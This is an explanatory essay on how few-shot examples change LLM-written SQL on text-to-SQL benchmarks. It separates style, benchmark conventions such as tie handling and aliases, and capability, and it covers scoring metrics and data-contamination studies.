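# What few-shot examples change in code written by language models: style, benchmark conventions and capability

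## Few-shot prompts, reference answers and the meaning of capability

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and continues it a piece at a time. The prompt can be a question or the opening lines of a program. Programmers use these models to write code, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with reference answers. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved tasks, called demonstrations or examples, before the new one, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. Models often score higher with few-shot prompts.

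Few-shot examples can raise a model's score in two ways. They may enable the model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before, or the model could already solve them and the examples only showed it which of several acceptable answers the benchmark's authors prefer. Most of the evidence on this comes from text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the usual language for databases.

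### One table and a little SQL

A relational database keeps its data in tables. This one, `state`, describes three invented states:

| state_name | population |
|---|---|
| Ada | 5 |
| Bor | 5 |
| Cor | 9 |

In a query, the columns to return come after SELECT and the table comes after FROM. WHERE keeps only the rows that satisfy a condition, so `SELECT state_name FROM state WHERE population = 9` returns Cor.

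Now take the question "what state has the smallest population". It comes from GeoQuery, a benchmark about US geography, and Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used it to show how a model's query can differ from the reference. One way to answer it is to sort:

```sql
SELECT state_name FROM state ORDER BY population LIMIT 1
```

ORDER BY puts the rows in order of population, lowest first, and LIMIT 1 keeps the top row. Ada and Bor tie at 5, so the result is one of them, and nothing in the query determines which. Another way is to compute the minimum and then look for it:

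```sql
SELECT state_name FROM state
WHERE population = (SELECT MIN(population) FROM state)
```

The inner query, or subquery, returns 5, and the outer query returns every state with that population, here Ada and Bor. To find the largest value, the first pattern uses MAX instead of MIN, and the other adds DESC after ORDER BY. These two patterns are the argmax idioms. They return the same answer when only one state has the smallest population, so the difference is easy to overlook.

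Longer queries combine tables. Suppose a second table, `city(city_name, state_name)`, lists two cities, both in Cor:

```sql
SELECT T1.state_name, T2.city_name
FROM state AS T1 JOIN city AS T2 ON T1.state_name = T2.state_name
```

JOIN pairs each state with the cities whose `state_name` matches. T1 and T2 are aliases, or short names, for the tables. The result has two rows, and Cor appears in both, so a query that counts rows returns 2, while one that counts distinct states returns 1.

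Realistic queries mostly combine these parts. *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) gives the example of finding the school district in Wisconsin with the most federal revenue. The query joins a table of school finances to a table of state codes, keeps the Wisconsin rows, sorts them by revenue and takes the top one.

### What a few-shot prompt contains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the tokens so far, and a separate procedure uses the scores to pick the next one. That token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats. Rajkumar and colleagues always picked the token with the highest score, so the choice was not random.

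A few-shot prompt for the table of states could look like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE state (state_name text, population int)
-- what is the population of Cor
SELECT population FROM state WHERE state_name = 'Cor';
-- what state has the smallest population
SELECT
```

Lines that begin with two dashes are comments, which the database ignores. The prompt stops just after a SELECT, so the most likely continuation is the rest of a query. Without its second and third lines, it would be a zero-shot prompt. Rajkumar and colleagues used much the same layout, with three sample rows from each table and, in one version, five solved questions.

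Besides the task, that single demonstration shows a query with no explanation around it, keywords in capitals, one column in the result and no aliases. It does not show how to handle ties.

The terms zero-shot and few-shot took their present sense from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues typically gave the model between ten and 100 demonstrations, as many as its input could hold. They acknowledged that the zero-shot setting can be unfairly hard, since even a person asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what to include. A demonstration makes clear what is wanted without teaching anything about the subject.

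Few-shot prompting leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning continues the training and changes them. Lee and colleagues also call their setting few-shot, but they fine-tune on the six to 15 questions they set aside for each database.

Unchanged weights do not prove that a model has gained no ability from its prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from training. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued for recognition, at least for some tasks. A handful of sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French, they argued, so translation examples must mainly direct the model to what it already knows. They tested two GPT-3 models using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On the larger model, a zero-shot prompt with just the names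 of the two languages and a colon scored 33.3, while a prompt with ten examples in the original format scored 27.9. On the smaller model, the ten-example prompt was slightly ahead, 25.1 to 23.5. The test covers only one task on two old models, but it shows that examples are sometimes unnecessary.

Few-shot prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, but this doesn't settle how much the model can do with the examples in its prompt. *Learning without training* (2025) proves that a block of a language model gives the same output with context in its input as it would without that context after a particular small change to its weights. This change is never actually made; the two computations are simply equivalent.

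### The benchmarks and their reference queries

GeoQuery covers a single database of US geography, and Scholar covers a single database of academic publications. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) reports that GeoQuery has 877 questions but only 246 distinct queries after particular names are replaced with placeholders. Scholar has 817 questions and 193 distinct queries by the same count.

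*Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) explains that Spider is split by database, so a model is tested on tables that were absent from its training set. Lee and colleagues list 7,000 training questions on 140 databases and 1,034 development questions on another 20. The development set is public, and most studies use it for testing.

BIRD is a newer benchmark of the same general kind, in which questions come with short notes, called evidence, that explain terms or values. It has 1,534 development questions on 11 databases. *Know Your Context Bank* (Li, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) counts 6,980 usable training entries on 69 other databases. Researchers usually take their demonstrations from training sets like these.

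The benchmark supplies a reference (or "gold") query for each question, and a model's query earns credit by agreeing with it. Some reference queries are plainly wrong, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) calls current benchmarks unreliable for this reason. Li and colleagues had two language models audit the BIRD development set. At least one model flagged 331 entries, and the audit removed 97 for which both models agreed that the query did not answer the question. Even a defensible reference query may be only one of several defensible queries for the same question.

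### Style, convention and capability

Style covers the features of code that don't affect its result. `SELECT STATEalias0.state_name FROM state AS STATEalias0` and `select state_name from state` return the same names whatever the table contains. The alias in the first query comes from Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, who standardized aliases, capitalization and spacing in GeoQuery, Scholar and several other datasets. They checked with automated tests and by eye that the queries kept their meaning.

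A convention is a dataset's usual way of settling a choice that neither the question nor its notes decide. For "What state has the smallest population", if the states Ada and Bor tie, Ada alone is a reasonable answer, and so is Ada and Bor. Li and colleagues give examples from ordinary business: a share of refunded orders can be 0.42 or 42, and "Which store sold the most?" can return one store or every store that tied. They observe that no analyst would stop to ask which is meant. Each organisation settles on one way of writing such queries, and its convention may be useful to know there.

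Benchmarks also follow different conventions for ambiguous questions. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) examines the reference queries for questions that ask for an extreme value without saying what to do about ties. These queries return one row for more than 90% of the questions written for BIRD and Spider, but for only 21 of the 247 that Spider imported from GeoQuery and an older restaurant dataset. For BIRD's question "Who is the tallest superhero?" the reference gives one hero, although two share the greatest height. The gap can be much larger when a query counts rows after a join. For one BIRD question about how many accounts made a certain kind of transaction, the reference answer is 2,260, the number of joined rows, but there are only 55 different accounts. In all, the paper identifies 156 BIRD development questions, about one in ten, whose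 answer changes under the other reading.

Benchmark conventions can be written down. For example, the annotation guidelines for the benchmark *ARCS* (2026) specify that queries return all ties for a maximum and do not multiply percentages by 100.

Telling a convention from a mistake takes judgement. For the BIRD question about molecules "with double bonded oxygen", the reference counts every molecule that contains an oxygen atom and a double bond somewhere. Both language models that reviewed the question for Xu and colleagues accepted only molecules in which the oxygen is part of the double bond, so the wording settled the choice and the reference was wrong. At the other extreme, nearly everyone who writes SQL takes "between" to include both end points, so that convention has more or less become the word's meaning. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 307 test cases that automatic checks had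 passed as open and rejected 75, mostly for reasons like these.

Capability is what a model can do when the task specifies everything the answer needs. If the request is for every state whose population equals the smallest in the table, the correct answer is both Ada and Bor, and a model that returns only Ada has failed. If the request is for exactly one state with the smallest population, either name is correct. A model that reliably handles both requests, on this table and others, has the capability, whichever idiom it uses for the original question.

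### Why one score is indirect evidence

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) analyse claims about capability. Their recurring example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room Kevin makes mistakes, but he still has the skill. Cognitive scientists call the skill competence and the behaviour on a given occasion performance. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt among the background conditions of a test, like the light in Kevin's room.

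By their definition, roughly, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. A model counts as trying when aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which implies nothing about its intentions. They propose testing this by checking that the output changes when the task changes but stays the same when only the wording does. With the table of states, replacing "smallest" with "largest" should change the query's result, while rephrasing the question as "which state has the fewest people" should not.

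On Harding and Sharadin's account, few-shot examples can work by getting a model to try the intended task instead of a different one. They contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, which they think makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They offer this as a way of interpreting results, so it doesn't establish what the examples did in a particular experiment. It is useful for thinking about ties, because "return one of the smallest" and "return all of the smallest" are separate tasks. A model that answers Ada may have succeeded at the first without attempting the second, but a benchmark with a single reference query records this as a failure. If one demonstration with a MIN subquery then gets the model to return all of the smallest, the score goes up even though the model could already write both queries.

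A benchmark score can fall well short of a model's capability. Xu and colleagues tested four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI on BIRD questions they had held back for the purpose. The models answered between 49% and 74% of the questions correctly as worded, and 96% to 100% when given an exact description of what the reference query computes. That description supplies the steps and the output columns as well as the choices the question leaves open, so conventions account for only part of the gap. In a narrower test, where each request stated one reading of a single choice, the models were right in 80% to 98% of cases.

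A score can also overstate a model's capability. `ORDER BY population LIMIT 2` returns Ada and Bor, the right answer to a request for all the tied states, but only because exactly two states tie. If Bor's population grew to 6, the query would still return both states, even though they would no longer tie. Harding and Sharadin require that success not be a coincidence of this sort, and they also exclude the recall of memorised test answers. Repetition within a benchmark also inflates scores. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a simple system that picks a query template from the training data and fills in the names. It cannot produce a query of any new form, but it was competitive with earlier systems on several datasets.

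Another complication is what to count as the model. Harding and Sharadin define it as the weights and architecture, excluding the prompt, but they regard this as their own convention and allow that anything held fixed across every evaluation may count as part of the model. A company that ships a product with the same ten examples in every prompt can reasonably test the model and examples together. The results then describe that combination and may not carry over to the same model with ten different examples.

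## What changed when Codex was shown ten GeoQuery examples

OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on code from GitHub. In 2022 Rajkumar and colleagues tested how well Codex could write SQL, first with no examples and then with up to 40. Their paper includes queries that Codex wrote for the same question with and without examples, so readers can see what changed.

They tested two sizes of Codex, cushman and the larger davinci, along with four sizes of GPT-3. On Spider, with no examples, accuracy depended heavily on how the prompt described the database. When the prompt contained only the question, davinci Codex's queries returned the same result as the reference query for 8.3% of questions. Adding table definitions raised this to 59.9%, and adding three sample rows from each table as well raised it to 67.0%. Using ten rows per table instead lowered it to 63.3%. By a stricter measure,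 which compares results on several databases, the three-row prompt scored 55.1%.

### Failed queries that a person would accept

Rajkumar and colleagues then randomly sampled 100 queries from the three-row prompt that ran without an error but failed the stricter measure. A human annotator judged 31 of them acceptable.

| Annotator's judgement | Share | Question | Reference query | Codex's query |
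|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable: extra columns | 8% | "List names of conductors in descending order of years of work" | Returns names | Returns names and years of work |
| Acceptable: different column | 5% | "What are all the makers and models?" | Returns each maker's ID number | Returns each maker's name |
| Acceptable: ties | 4% | Details of the country with the lowest population | Sorts and keeps one country | Returns every country at the minimum |
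| Acceptable: other | 14% | Asian countries with more people than "any country in Africa" | Compares with the least populous African country | Compares with the most populous |
| Wrong: shortcut | 14% | City and country of Alton airport | Looks up the name Alton | Looks up the code ALN |
| Wrong: grouping | 4% | Makers with more than three car models | Groups by the maker's ID | Groups by the maker's name |
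| Wrong: other | 51% | Best mileage among cars with eight cylinders "or produced before 1980" | Accepts either condition | Requires both |

The first three rows show differences of convention. For the car makers, most people would probably prefer Codex's answer, since an ID number means little by itself. But Spider's reference answers don't consistently use IDs. For the question "Which airlines have a flight with source airport AHD?", the reference returns the airlines' names and Codex returned their ID numbers. Rajkumar and colleagues describe such conventions as specific to each database, so examples from one Spider database may not help with another.

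The shortcuts, by contrast, are real errors, even when they return the right answer. The question about Alton airport never mentions the code ALN, so Codex must have taken it from the sample rows or from its training. The query works only if the database contains that code for Alton. The grouping errors are also real, despite the study's label for them, "GROUP BY convention". If two car makers had the same name, Codex's query would merge them.

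The 31 acceptable queries correspond to about 11% of all the queries Codex wrote for Spider. If such queries had earned credit, its score on the stricter measure would have been about 66% instead of 55%. This figure is rough because it comes from a sample of 100, so the true share of acceptable queries could plausibly be between 23% and 41%. The share for ties is based on four queries. Some of the judgements are also debatable, such as whether a list of ID numbers answers a question about which airlines fly from an airport.

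Rajkumar and colleagues suggested that better prompts or a few examples might fix these mismatches. They didn't try this on Spider. They ran their few-shot experiments on GeoQuery and Scholar, and did not repeat the error analysis on those datasets.

### Adding examples on GeoQuery and Scholar

GeoQuery and Scholar each have a single database, so an example shows how the benchmark's queries are written for the same tables used in the test. Rajkumar and colleagues grouped the training questions by query template, which is the structure left after removing particular names and values. For a prompt with n examples, they picked one random question from each of the n most frequent templates.

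The solved questions went into the three-row prompt, just before the new question. Davinci Codex had a context window of 4,096 tokens, which left room for 40 GeoQuery examples but only ten from Scholar, where the queries are longer and the database is more complex. Cushman's window was half as large, with room for ten GeoQuery examples or five from Scholar.

For comparison, they fine-tuned T5-3B, an older language model with three billion weights, first on Spider and then on the same examples that Codex had in its prompt. They chose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, from five options in the 20-example setting.

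The study plots the few-shot scores without printing their values, but it states which model scored higher. On GeoQuery, both sizes of Codex beat T5-3B even with no examples, and davinci Codex with up to 40 examples beat it by a large margin. On Scholar, T5-3B scored higher with no examples, but Codex scored higher with five and ten. T5-3B needed much more data to do well. After fine-tuning on the whole training set, it reached 85.7% on GeoQuery (549 examples) and 87.2% on Scholar (499 examples).

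These results don't show that prompting is better than fine-tuning in general, because Codex was probably a far larger model and had seen much more code. The code seems to have mattered. GPT-3 davinci, which Rajkumar and colleagues presume to be the same size as davinci Codex, did poorly on GeoQuery even with a handful of solved questions, which evidently couldn't make up for its weak SQL.

Rajkumar and colleagues speculated that Codex started well on GeoQuery because it already tended to write queries in GeoQuery's style. GeoQuery's queries usually find a largest or smallest value with a subquery, whereas Spider's usually sort and keep one row, as T5-3B had just learned to do. Codex's answer to the Spider question about the least populous country fits this idea, since it used a MIN subquery where the reference query sorts. However, Codex did the opposite on one of the GeoQuery questions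 printed in the paper.

### Three queries before and after

Rajkumar and colleagues picked that question and two others by hand to illustrate how davinci Codex improved with ten examples. Because the three were hand-picked, they show what kinds of change took place but not how common each was. Codex generated its output without random sampling, so the differences come from the prompt.

All ten examples use generated aliases such as `STATEalias0` and return exactly one column. Only one contains a subquery, which computes the largest population with MAX to find the biggest city in Nebraska. Another translates "major cities in texas" into cities with more than 150,000 people, a threshold nobody could work out from the table definitions.

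With no examples, Codex answered "what state has the smallest population" by sorting:

```sql
SELECT state_name FROM state ORDER BY population LIMIT 1
```

With ten examples, its query began like this:

```sql
SELECT STATEalias0.STATE_NAME FROM STATE AS STATEalias0
```

The rest of the query was the MIN idiom, with the table named `STATEalias1` inside the subquery. The aliases and capital letters are the most noticeable changes, but they only affect style. Replacing the sort with a subquery is a change of convention, because the second query returns every tied state. None of the ten examples involves finding the smallest of anything, so Codex adapted the query for the biggest city in Nebraska, replacing MAX with MIN and cities with states.

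These two idioms can also give different results when data is missing. GeoQuery's table definition allows a state to have no recorded population. SQLite, the database system named in the prompts, puts missing values first when it sorts from lowest to highest, so on a table with such gaps the sorting query would wrongly return a state whose population is unknown. MIN skips missing values, so switching to MIN would fix the error.

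The second question was "what is the population of the state with the largest area". With no examples, Codex wrote:

```sql
SELECT state_name, population FROM state
WHERE area = (SELECT MAX(area) FROM state)
```

Codex's first query returned the right population along with the state's name. With ten examples, Codex added aliases and returned only the population. Dropping the name is best seen as adopting a convention about which columns to return. This choice is less open than how to handle ties, because the question is only about a population and a program written to take a single number could fail if it received two columns.

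Codex used a MAX subquery here without having seen any examples, so it could already write that idiom. In the previous pair, on the smallest population, the examples changed which idiom it chose.

The third question, "which states border iowa", is the only one of the three where Codex's first query could not run at all:

```sql
-- with no examples
SELECT state_name FROM border WHERE border = 'iowa'

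-- with ten examples (aliases left out here)
SELECT border FROM border_info WHERE state_name = 'iowa'
```

GeoQuery has no table called `border`; `border is one of the two columns in the table `border_info`. A database would reject the first query with an error, so the new table name corrects a real mistake. Both prompts included the definition of `border_info`, with its correct name and three of its rows, so the examples didn't supply a fact that Codex had been missing. Codex had failed to use the definition in the first query.

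One of the ten examples contains a query for the states that border Missouri. Codex's second query is identical except that it has Iowa in place of Missouri. In their heading for the pair, Rajkumar and colleagues credit a "very similar query" in the prompt. Codex did correct its mistake, but we can't tell from this pair whether ten examples would stop it from inventing a table name if none of them used the right table. Similar mistakes were fairly common. On Spider, with no examples, 8.4% of Codex's queries were invalid, and more than half of those named a column that did not exist.

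The two queries also search the table in opposite directions. The first searches the neighbour column for Iowa and returns the matching states, while the second searches the state column for Iowa and returns its neighbours. If the table lists every border from both sides, both directions give the same states, and correcting the table name would have been enough to fix the first query. If it lists each border only once, either direction could miss some of Iowa's neighbours.

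In all three cases, the query Codex wrote with ten examples matches the reference except for the final semicolon. Only one of the three changes includes a definite repair. In the other two, Codex mainly switched to a different acceptable answer, so comparing the texts alone could overstate how much it improved.

### Where the aliases came from

People did not write `STATEalias0` when they first translated GeoQuery's questions into SQL. The benchmark's original queries were in Prolog, a logic programming language. Iyer, Konstas and colleagues (2017) explain in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* that earlier researchers had built a relational database for GeoQuery and written SQL for 700 of its 880 questions. Iyer and colleagues wrote the remaining queries and also created Scholar. Their sample academic query uses plain table names, as in `paper.year`, and their sample flight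 query uses short aliases such as `f1`.

The generated names date from 2018, when Finegan-Dollak and colleagues standardised the queries. Their code gave each table an alias made of the table's name, the word "alias" and a number that counts the table's uses within the query, starting from zero. The subquery about the smallest population contains `STATEalias1` because it uses the `state` table for the second time in the query.

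When Codex writes `STATEalias0`, it is copying the output of a formatting program. Few programmers would choose such a name, and it makes the query longer and harder to read. We can infer from the name that the examples affected what Codex wrote, but not whether Codex got better at SQL.

The same rewriting put the columns after SELECT into alphabetical order. This is slightly more than a style change because it alters the order of columns in the result. For Spider's question about the least populous country, Codex returned the three columns in the order the question lists them, but the reference query did not.

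GeoQuery's way of finding the largest or smallest value is different, because the formatting program did not choose it. It is also not completely uniform. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues describe a question that asks which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population. The reference query sorts the states and keeps the top one. One of the systems they tested used a MAX subquery instead, and their text-matching score marked this wrong even though they considered the two queries equivalent. They also found 17 groups of equivalent GeoQuery questions with different SQL, affecting 39 queries in all.

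These exceptions matter for few-shot prompts because the ten examples contain only one query that finds a largest value, and it uses the dataset's usual idiom. A model that imitates it will match most of GeoQuery's reference queries but not the one about Pennsylvania's neighbours. A different random draw could have included an exception instead.

### What missing aliases show about memorisation

Codex was trained on data from GitHub, which hosts Spider's development questions and their reference queries, so it may have seen the test answers during training (contamination). Rajkumar and colleagues argued that this did not explain their results, partly because Codex never used the table aliases T1, T2 and so on when it answered Spider questions without examples, even though Spider's reference queries use them consistently.

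This is good evidence that Codex was not reciting the reference queries, because it would have reproduced their aliases too. In a more direct test, Rajkumar and colleagues gave Codex word-for-word fragments of the Spider file from GitHub, and it failed to reproduce any of the file's contents. *Adapt and Decompose* (2023) makes the same argument about aliases for its own experiments. As a further precaution, it tests on KaggleDBQA, on the grounds that that benchmark's evaluation files were not on GitHub.

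But a model can benefit from having seen a benchmark without reproducing its text. For example, it might have learned which tables a question requires, then written the query in its own style, without T1 or T2. Spider's aliases are about equally likely to be absent whether Codex had absorbed this sort of knowledge from Spider or had never seen it, so their absence isn't evidence for either.

Ten GeoQuery examples were enough to change Codex's aliases completely. Aliases depend so strongly on the prompt that they are weak evidence of what a model remembers. The appearance of `STATEalias0` in the ten-example queries is not evidence that Codex had memorised GeoQuery, because the name was in the prompt.

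Another argument from Rajkumar and colleagues is that Codex scored just 8.3% when the prompt contained only the question, even though that prompt looked most like the file on GitHub. This makes simple recall of question-query pairs unlikely. They also tested Codex on Spider-Realistic, a version of part of Spider whose questions no longer mention column names. Codex scored 60.2%, although the dataset was not publicly available on GitHub. This is weaker evidence, because only the questions had changed, so any familiarity with Spider's databases would still have helped.

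Later studies looked for this less obvious kind of contamination. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3. They wrote a new benchmark, Termite, with ten databases and 202 questions, and distributed it encrypted to keep it out of training data. First they hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked the model to fill them in. It recovered 33% of the hidden names in Spider but only 13% in Termite. Some names are easy to guess from the others, but for two Spider databases the model got every hidden name right.

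GPT-3.5 also wrote better queries for Spider, with no examples in the prompt:

| Difficulty | Spider | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 74% |
| Medium | 77% | 67% |
| Hard | 49% | 28% |
| Extra hard | 31% | 31% |

Next, Ranaldi and colleagues removed the sample data and the statements that link tables, reasoning that a model would lose less accuracy on a database it had memorized. Accuracy on easy questions stayed at about 90% on Spider and fell from 74% to 62% on Termite. On hard questions, it stayed at 49% on Spider and fell from 28% to 23% on Termite. On medium questions, however, it fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite.

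Ranaldi and colleagues attributed the gap between the two benchmarks to contamination. The column names are strong evidence that GPT-3.5 had some prior knowledge of Spider, but the difference in scores could instead be due to Termite and Spider following different conventions. To check that the benchmarks were equally hard, the researchers asked ten people who knew SQL to pick the correct query out of three, and the participants did about equally well on both. This shows that people could recognise a correct query, but not that someone writing one from scratch would choose the same columns or handle ties in the same way as the reference.

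*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to reword benchmark questions in ten ways, then ranked the versions by how far their grammatical structure differed from the original. A model that relies on having seen the original question should do worse as the wording moves away from it. On Spider, from 2018, the accuracy of the six models tested fell steadily with this distance, and every model's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on the most distant versions. On BIRD, from 2023, accuracy hardly changed.

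Safarzadeh and colleagues summarised the trend with Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals −1 when accuracy falls at every step and 0 when there is no trend. It averaged −0.89 for Spider and −0.35 for BIRD. The decline on Spider persisted when a different model did the rewording, and they found no sign that longer questions or fewer shared words explained it. They acknowledge that the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how their creators wrote the queries, as well as in age. In a sample of 100 Spider questions, people judged just over 85% of the rewordings to have the same meaning as the original, so some of the errors may come from altered questions.

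*How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) counted how often models reproduced BIRD's reference queries exactly, ignoring superficial formatting differences. Models from 2024 did so in 4.2% to 5.6% of cases. Some of these matches are expected by chance, because a simple question can have one obvious query. The low rate is evidence against the models reciting the reference queries wholesale, but like the missing aliases in Codex's queries, it can't rule out subtler effects of having seen the benchmark.

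Contamination can also distort how useful examples appear. A model that learned Spider's conventions in training will tend to follow them without examples, so it may gain less from a few-shot prompt than a model that knows SQL equally well but hasn't seen Spider.

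## How scoring turns a convention into points

A model's query earns a point when it matches the reference query, so the effect of few-shot examples on a score depends on how the benchmark defines a match. Exact-set match compares the clauses of the two queries. Execution accuracy compares their results on one database, and test-suite accuracy compares their results on several.

### The three scores

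Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reported exact-set match when they released the *Spider* benchmark, and their best model scored 12.4% on databases it had not seen. The scoring script splits each query into clauses, such as SELECT, WHERE and ORDER BY, and treats the contents of each clause as a set, so `SELECT name, age` matches `SELECT age, name`. A query scores 1 only if every clause is right (*SyntaxSQLNet*, 2018).

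Spider's own script is looser than this definition, so exact-set match can accept wrong queries as well as reject correct ones. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020) found in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* that the script does not check constants, so a query for Ada's population would match a reference query for Cor's. It also ignores table aliases and, because of a bug, join conditions.

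To measure execution accuracy, the scorer runs the model's query and the reference query on the benchmark's database and gives the point if the results are the same, however different the queries look. According to *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), BIRD compares the results as sets of rows, so row order and repeated rows make no difference. Two queries with different meanings can return the same rows on a particular database, so a wrong query can get the point by luck.

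Zhong and colleagues designed test-suite accuracy to make lucky matches rarer. They first make small changes to the reference query, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or dropping a condition. Spider's reference queries yielded an average of 94 variants each. They then generate 1,000 databases with the right tables and mostly random values. They keep a database only if the reference query and some variant return different results on it, after returning the same results on every database kept so far. A model's query must match the reference query's results on every database they kept.

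A single database failed to distinguish 5% of the variants from their reference queries, while the 1,000 random databases together failed on less than 1%. Zhong and colleagues also manually checked 100 queries on which their score disagreed with exact-set match, and their score was right each time. Spider's maintainers made it the official score in November 2020, according to the GitHub changelog of *Spider* (2018).

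### One question, four queries

Take the question about the state with the smallest population again, and suppose the reference query uses the MIN idiom, which keeps every state at the minimum. On the original table it returns both Ada and Bor, and if Bor's population grows to 6, it returns only Ada. Four other queries would score as follows:

| Model's query | Exact-set match | Execution accuracy, with the tie | Execution accuracy, without the tie | Test-suite accuracy |
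|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference query plus the alias `STATEalias0` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sort and keep one row (`LIMIT 1`) | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass, unless a database has a tie for the minimum |
| Reference query plus the column `population` | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Sort and keep two rows (`LIMIT 2`) | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Codex's switch to `STATEalias0` was the most visible change in its GeoQuery answers, but the alias has no effect on the score under any of these three rules. It would have earned credit in a comparison of the raw text.

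A query with the extra column always loses the point, whatever the database contains, even though it finds the right states. The choice of columns therefore loses more points than any other convention here.

The sorting query fails exact-set match because it has an ORDER BY clause that the reference lacks and no WHERE clause. Under execution accuracy, it passes only if the data contain no tie. The outcome would be much the same if the reference sorted and the model used MIN. Neither idiom is safer in general, so a model scores best by using whichever one the reference uses.

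The `LIMIT 2` query passes execution accuracy on the original table only by luck. It would fail a test suite if any of the suite's databases had a single smallest state.

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, measured how much these choices can lower a score. They rewrote the Spider reference queries ending in `LIMIT 1` to return every tied row, and repaired GROUP BY clauses that made part of the result arbitrary. These edits changed 206 of the 1,034 development queries. The researchers then scored the whole set against the originals, as if a model had written it.

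The rewritten set scored 81.6% on exact-set match, so about 190 of the 206 changed queries failed. On test-suite accuracy it scored 92.3%, so only about 80 failed. On BIRD, which had 252 changed queries, the rewritten set scored 96.9% on execution accuracy, so about 48 failed. A model that wrote flawless SQL in the rewritten conventions would lose these points on every run, and a few examples in the benchmark's original style might recover some of them.

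Most of the rewritten Spider queries passed the test suite, even though returning one tied row is different from returning all of them. Pourreza and Rafiei give the example of finding the stadium with the highest average attendance, where Spider's scripts accepted a sorting query and a MAX subquery as equivalent. They suspected that the test databases contained no ties. This is likely, because Zhong and colleagues fill ordinary numeric columns mainly with random numbers between about minus and plus nine quintillion, so two rows will rarely share the smallest value.

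A more thorough test suite would include ties, so it would count more differences of convention as failures. Klopfenstein and colleagues went further with SpotIt, which searches for a small database on which the model's query and the reference query give different results. Replacing BIRD's usual check with this search lowered the accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems by 11.3% to 14.2%. Some of the newly exposed differences came from the systems' mistakes, and others came from ambiguous questions or incorrect reference queries.

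### Form and results in a few-shot experiment

If examples mainly teach a model to write in the benchmark's style, exact-set match should rise much more than execution accuracy. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models*, published figures that allow this comparison. They tested several models on Spider's development questions, with up to five examples from its training set. The models are old now, but few studies report both scores at each step. With randomly chosen examples, three OpenAI models scored as follows, in percent:

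| Examples | GPT-4, exact-set | GPT-4, execution | GPT-3.5-Turbo, exact-set | GPT-3.5-Turbo, execution | text-davinci-003, exact-set | text-davinci-003, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 72.3 | 34.6 | 74.4 | 31.7 | 71.7 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 73.9 | 38.2 | 70.6 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 79.4 | 49.0 | 73.6 | 41.7 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 51.6 | 79.5 | 52.9 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 72.1 |

Five examples raised GPT-4's exact-set match by 29.5 points and its execution accuracy by 7.2. The gains were 18.3 and 1.3 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 17.3 and 0.4 for text-davinci-003. With one example, these two models wrote queries that looked more like Spider's, but their execution accuracy fell slightly.

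Subtracting GPT-4's exact-set match score from its execution score gives a rough idea of how often its queries were correct but written differently from the reference. With no examples, at least 50.2% of its queries returned the reference result but failed exact-set match. With five examples, at least 27.9% did. The examples came from different databases than the test questions, so the model could not have learned from them which tables or columns to use, but it could have learned how Spider's queries are usually written.

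This is good evidence that the examples changed the form of the queries much more than their results. But both style and capability can affect either score. Exact-set match can rise when a model stops joining the wrong table, because its query may then match the reference clause by clause. Conventions also affect execution accuracy whenever they change the result, so some of GPT-4's 7.2-point gain could have come from dropping extra columns.

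The totals also don't show how the results on individual questions changed. A gain of 0.4 points for text-davinci-003 might mean that almost nothing changed, or that the examples corrected 50 answers and made about 46 others wrong. Telling these apart requires the score for each question.

Random examples had only a small effect on results, but examples that resembled the question helped more. Gao and colleagues' method selects them by comparing both the wording of the questions and the structure of the queries, using a first attempt at the answer as a guide. With five of these examples, text-davinci-003 reached 80.5% execution accuracy, 8.4 points more than with random ones. GPT-4 gained 2.9 points on execution accuracy and 20.3 on exact-set match.

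The gap between scores for a query's form and scores for its results was much smaller for earlier systems. Zhong and colleagues examined 21 systems submitted to Spider by 2020 and found that exact-set match wrongly rejected 2.5% of queries on average, and 8.1% in the worst case. Developers generally trained those systems on Spider's own queries, so the systems had learned its conventions. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) likewise found that language models without fine-tuning behave differently from fine-tuned ones, and that the usual scores therefore fail to convey their performance.

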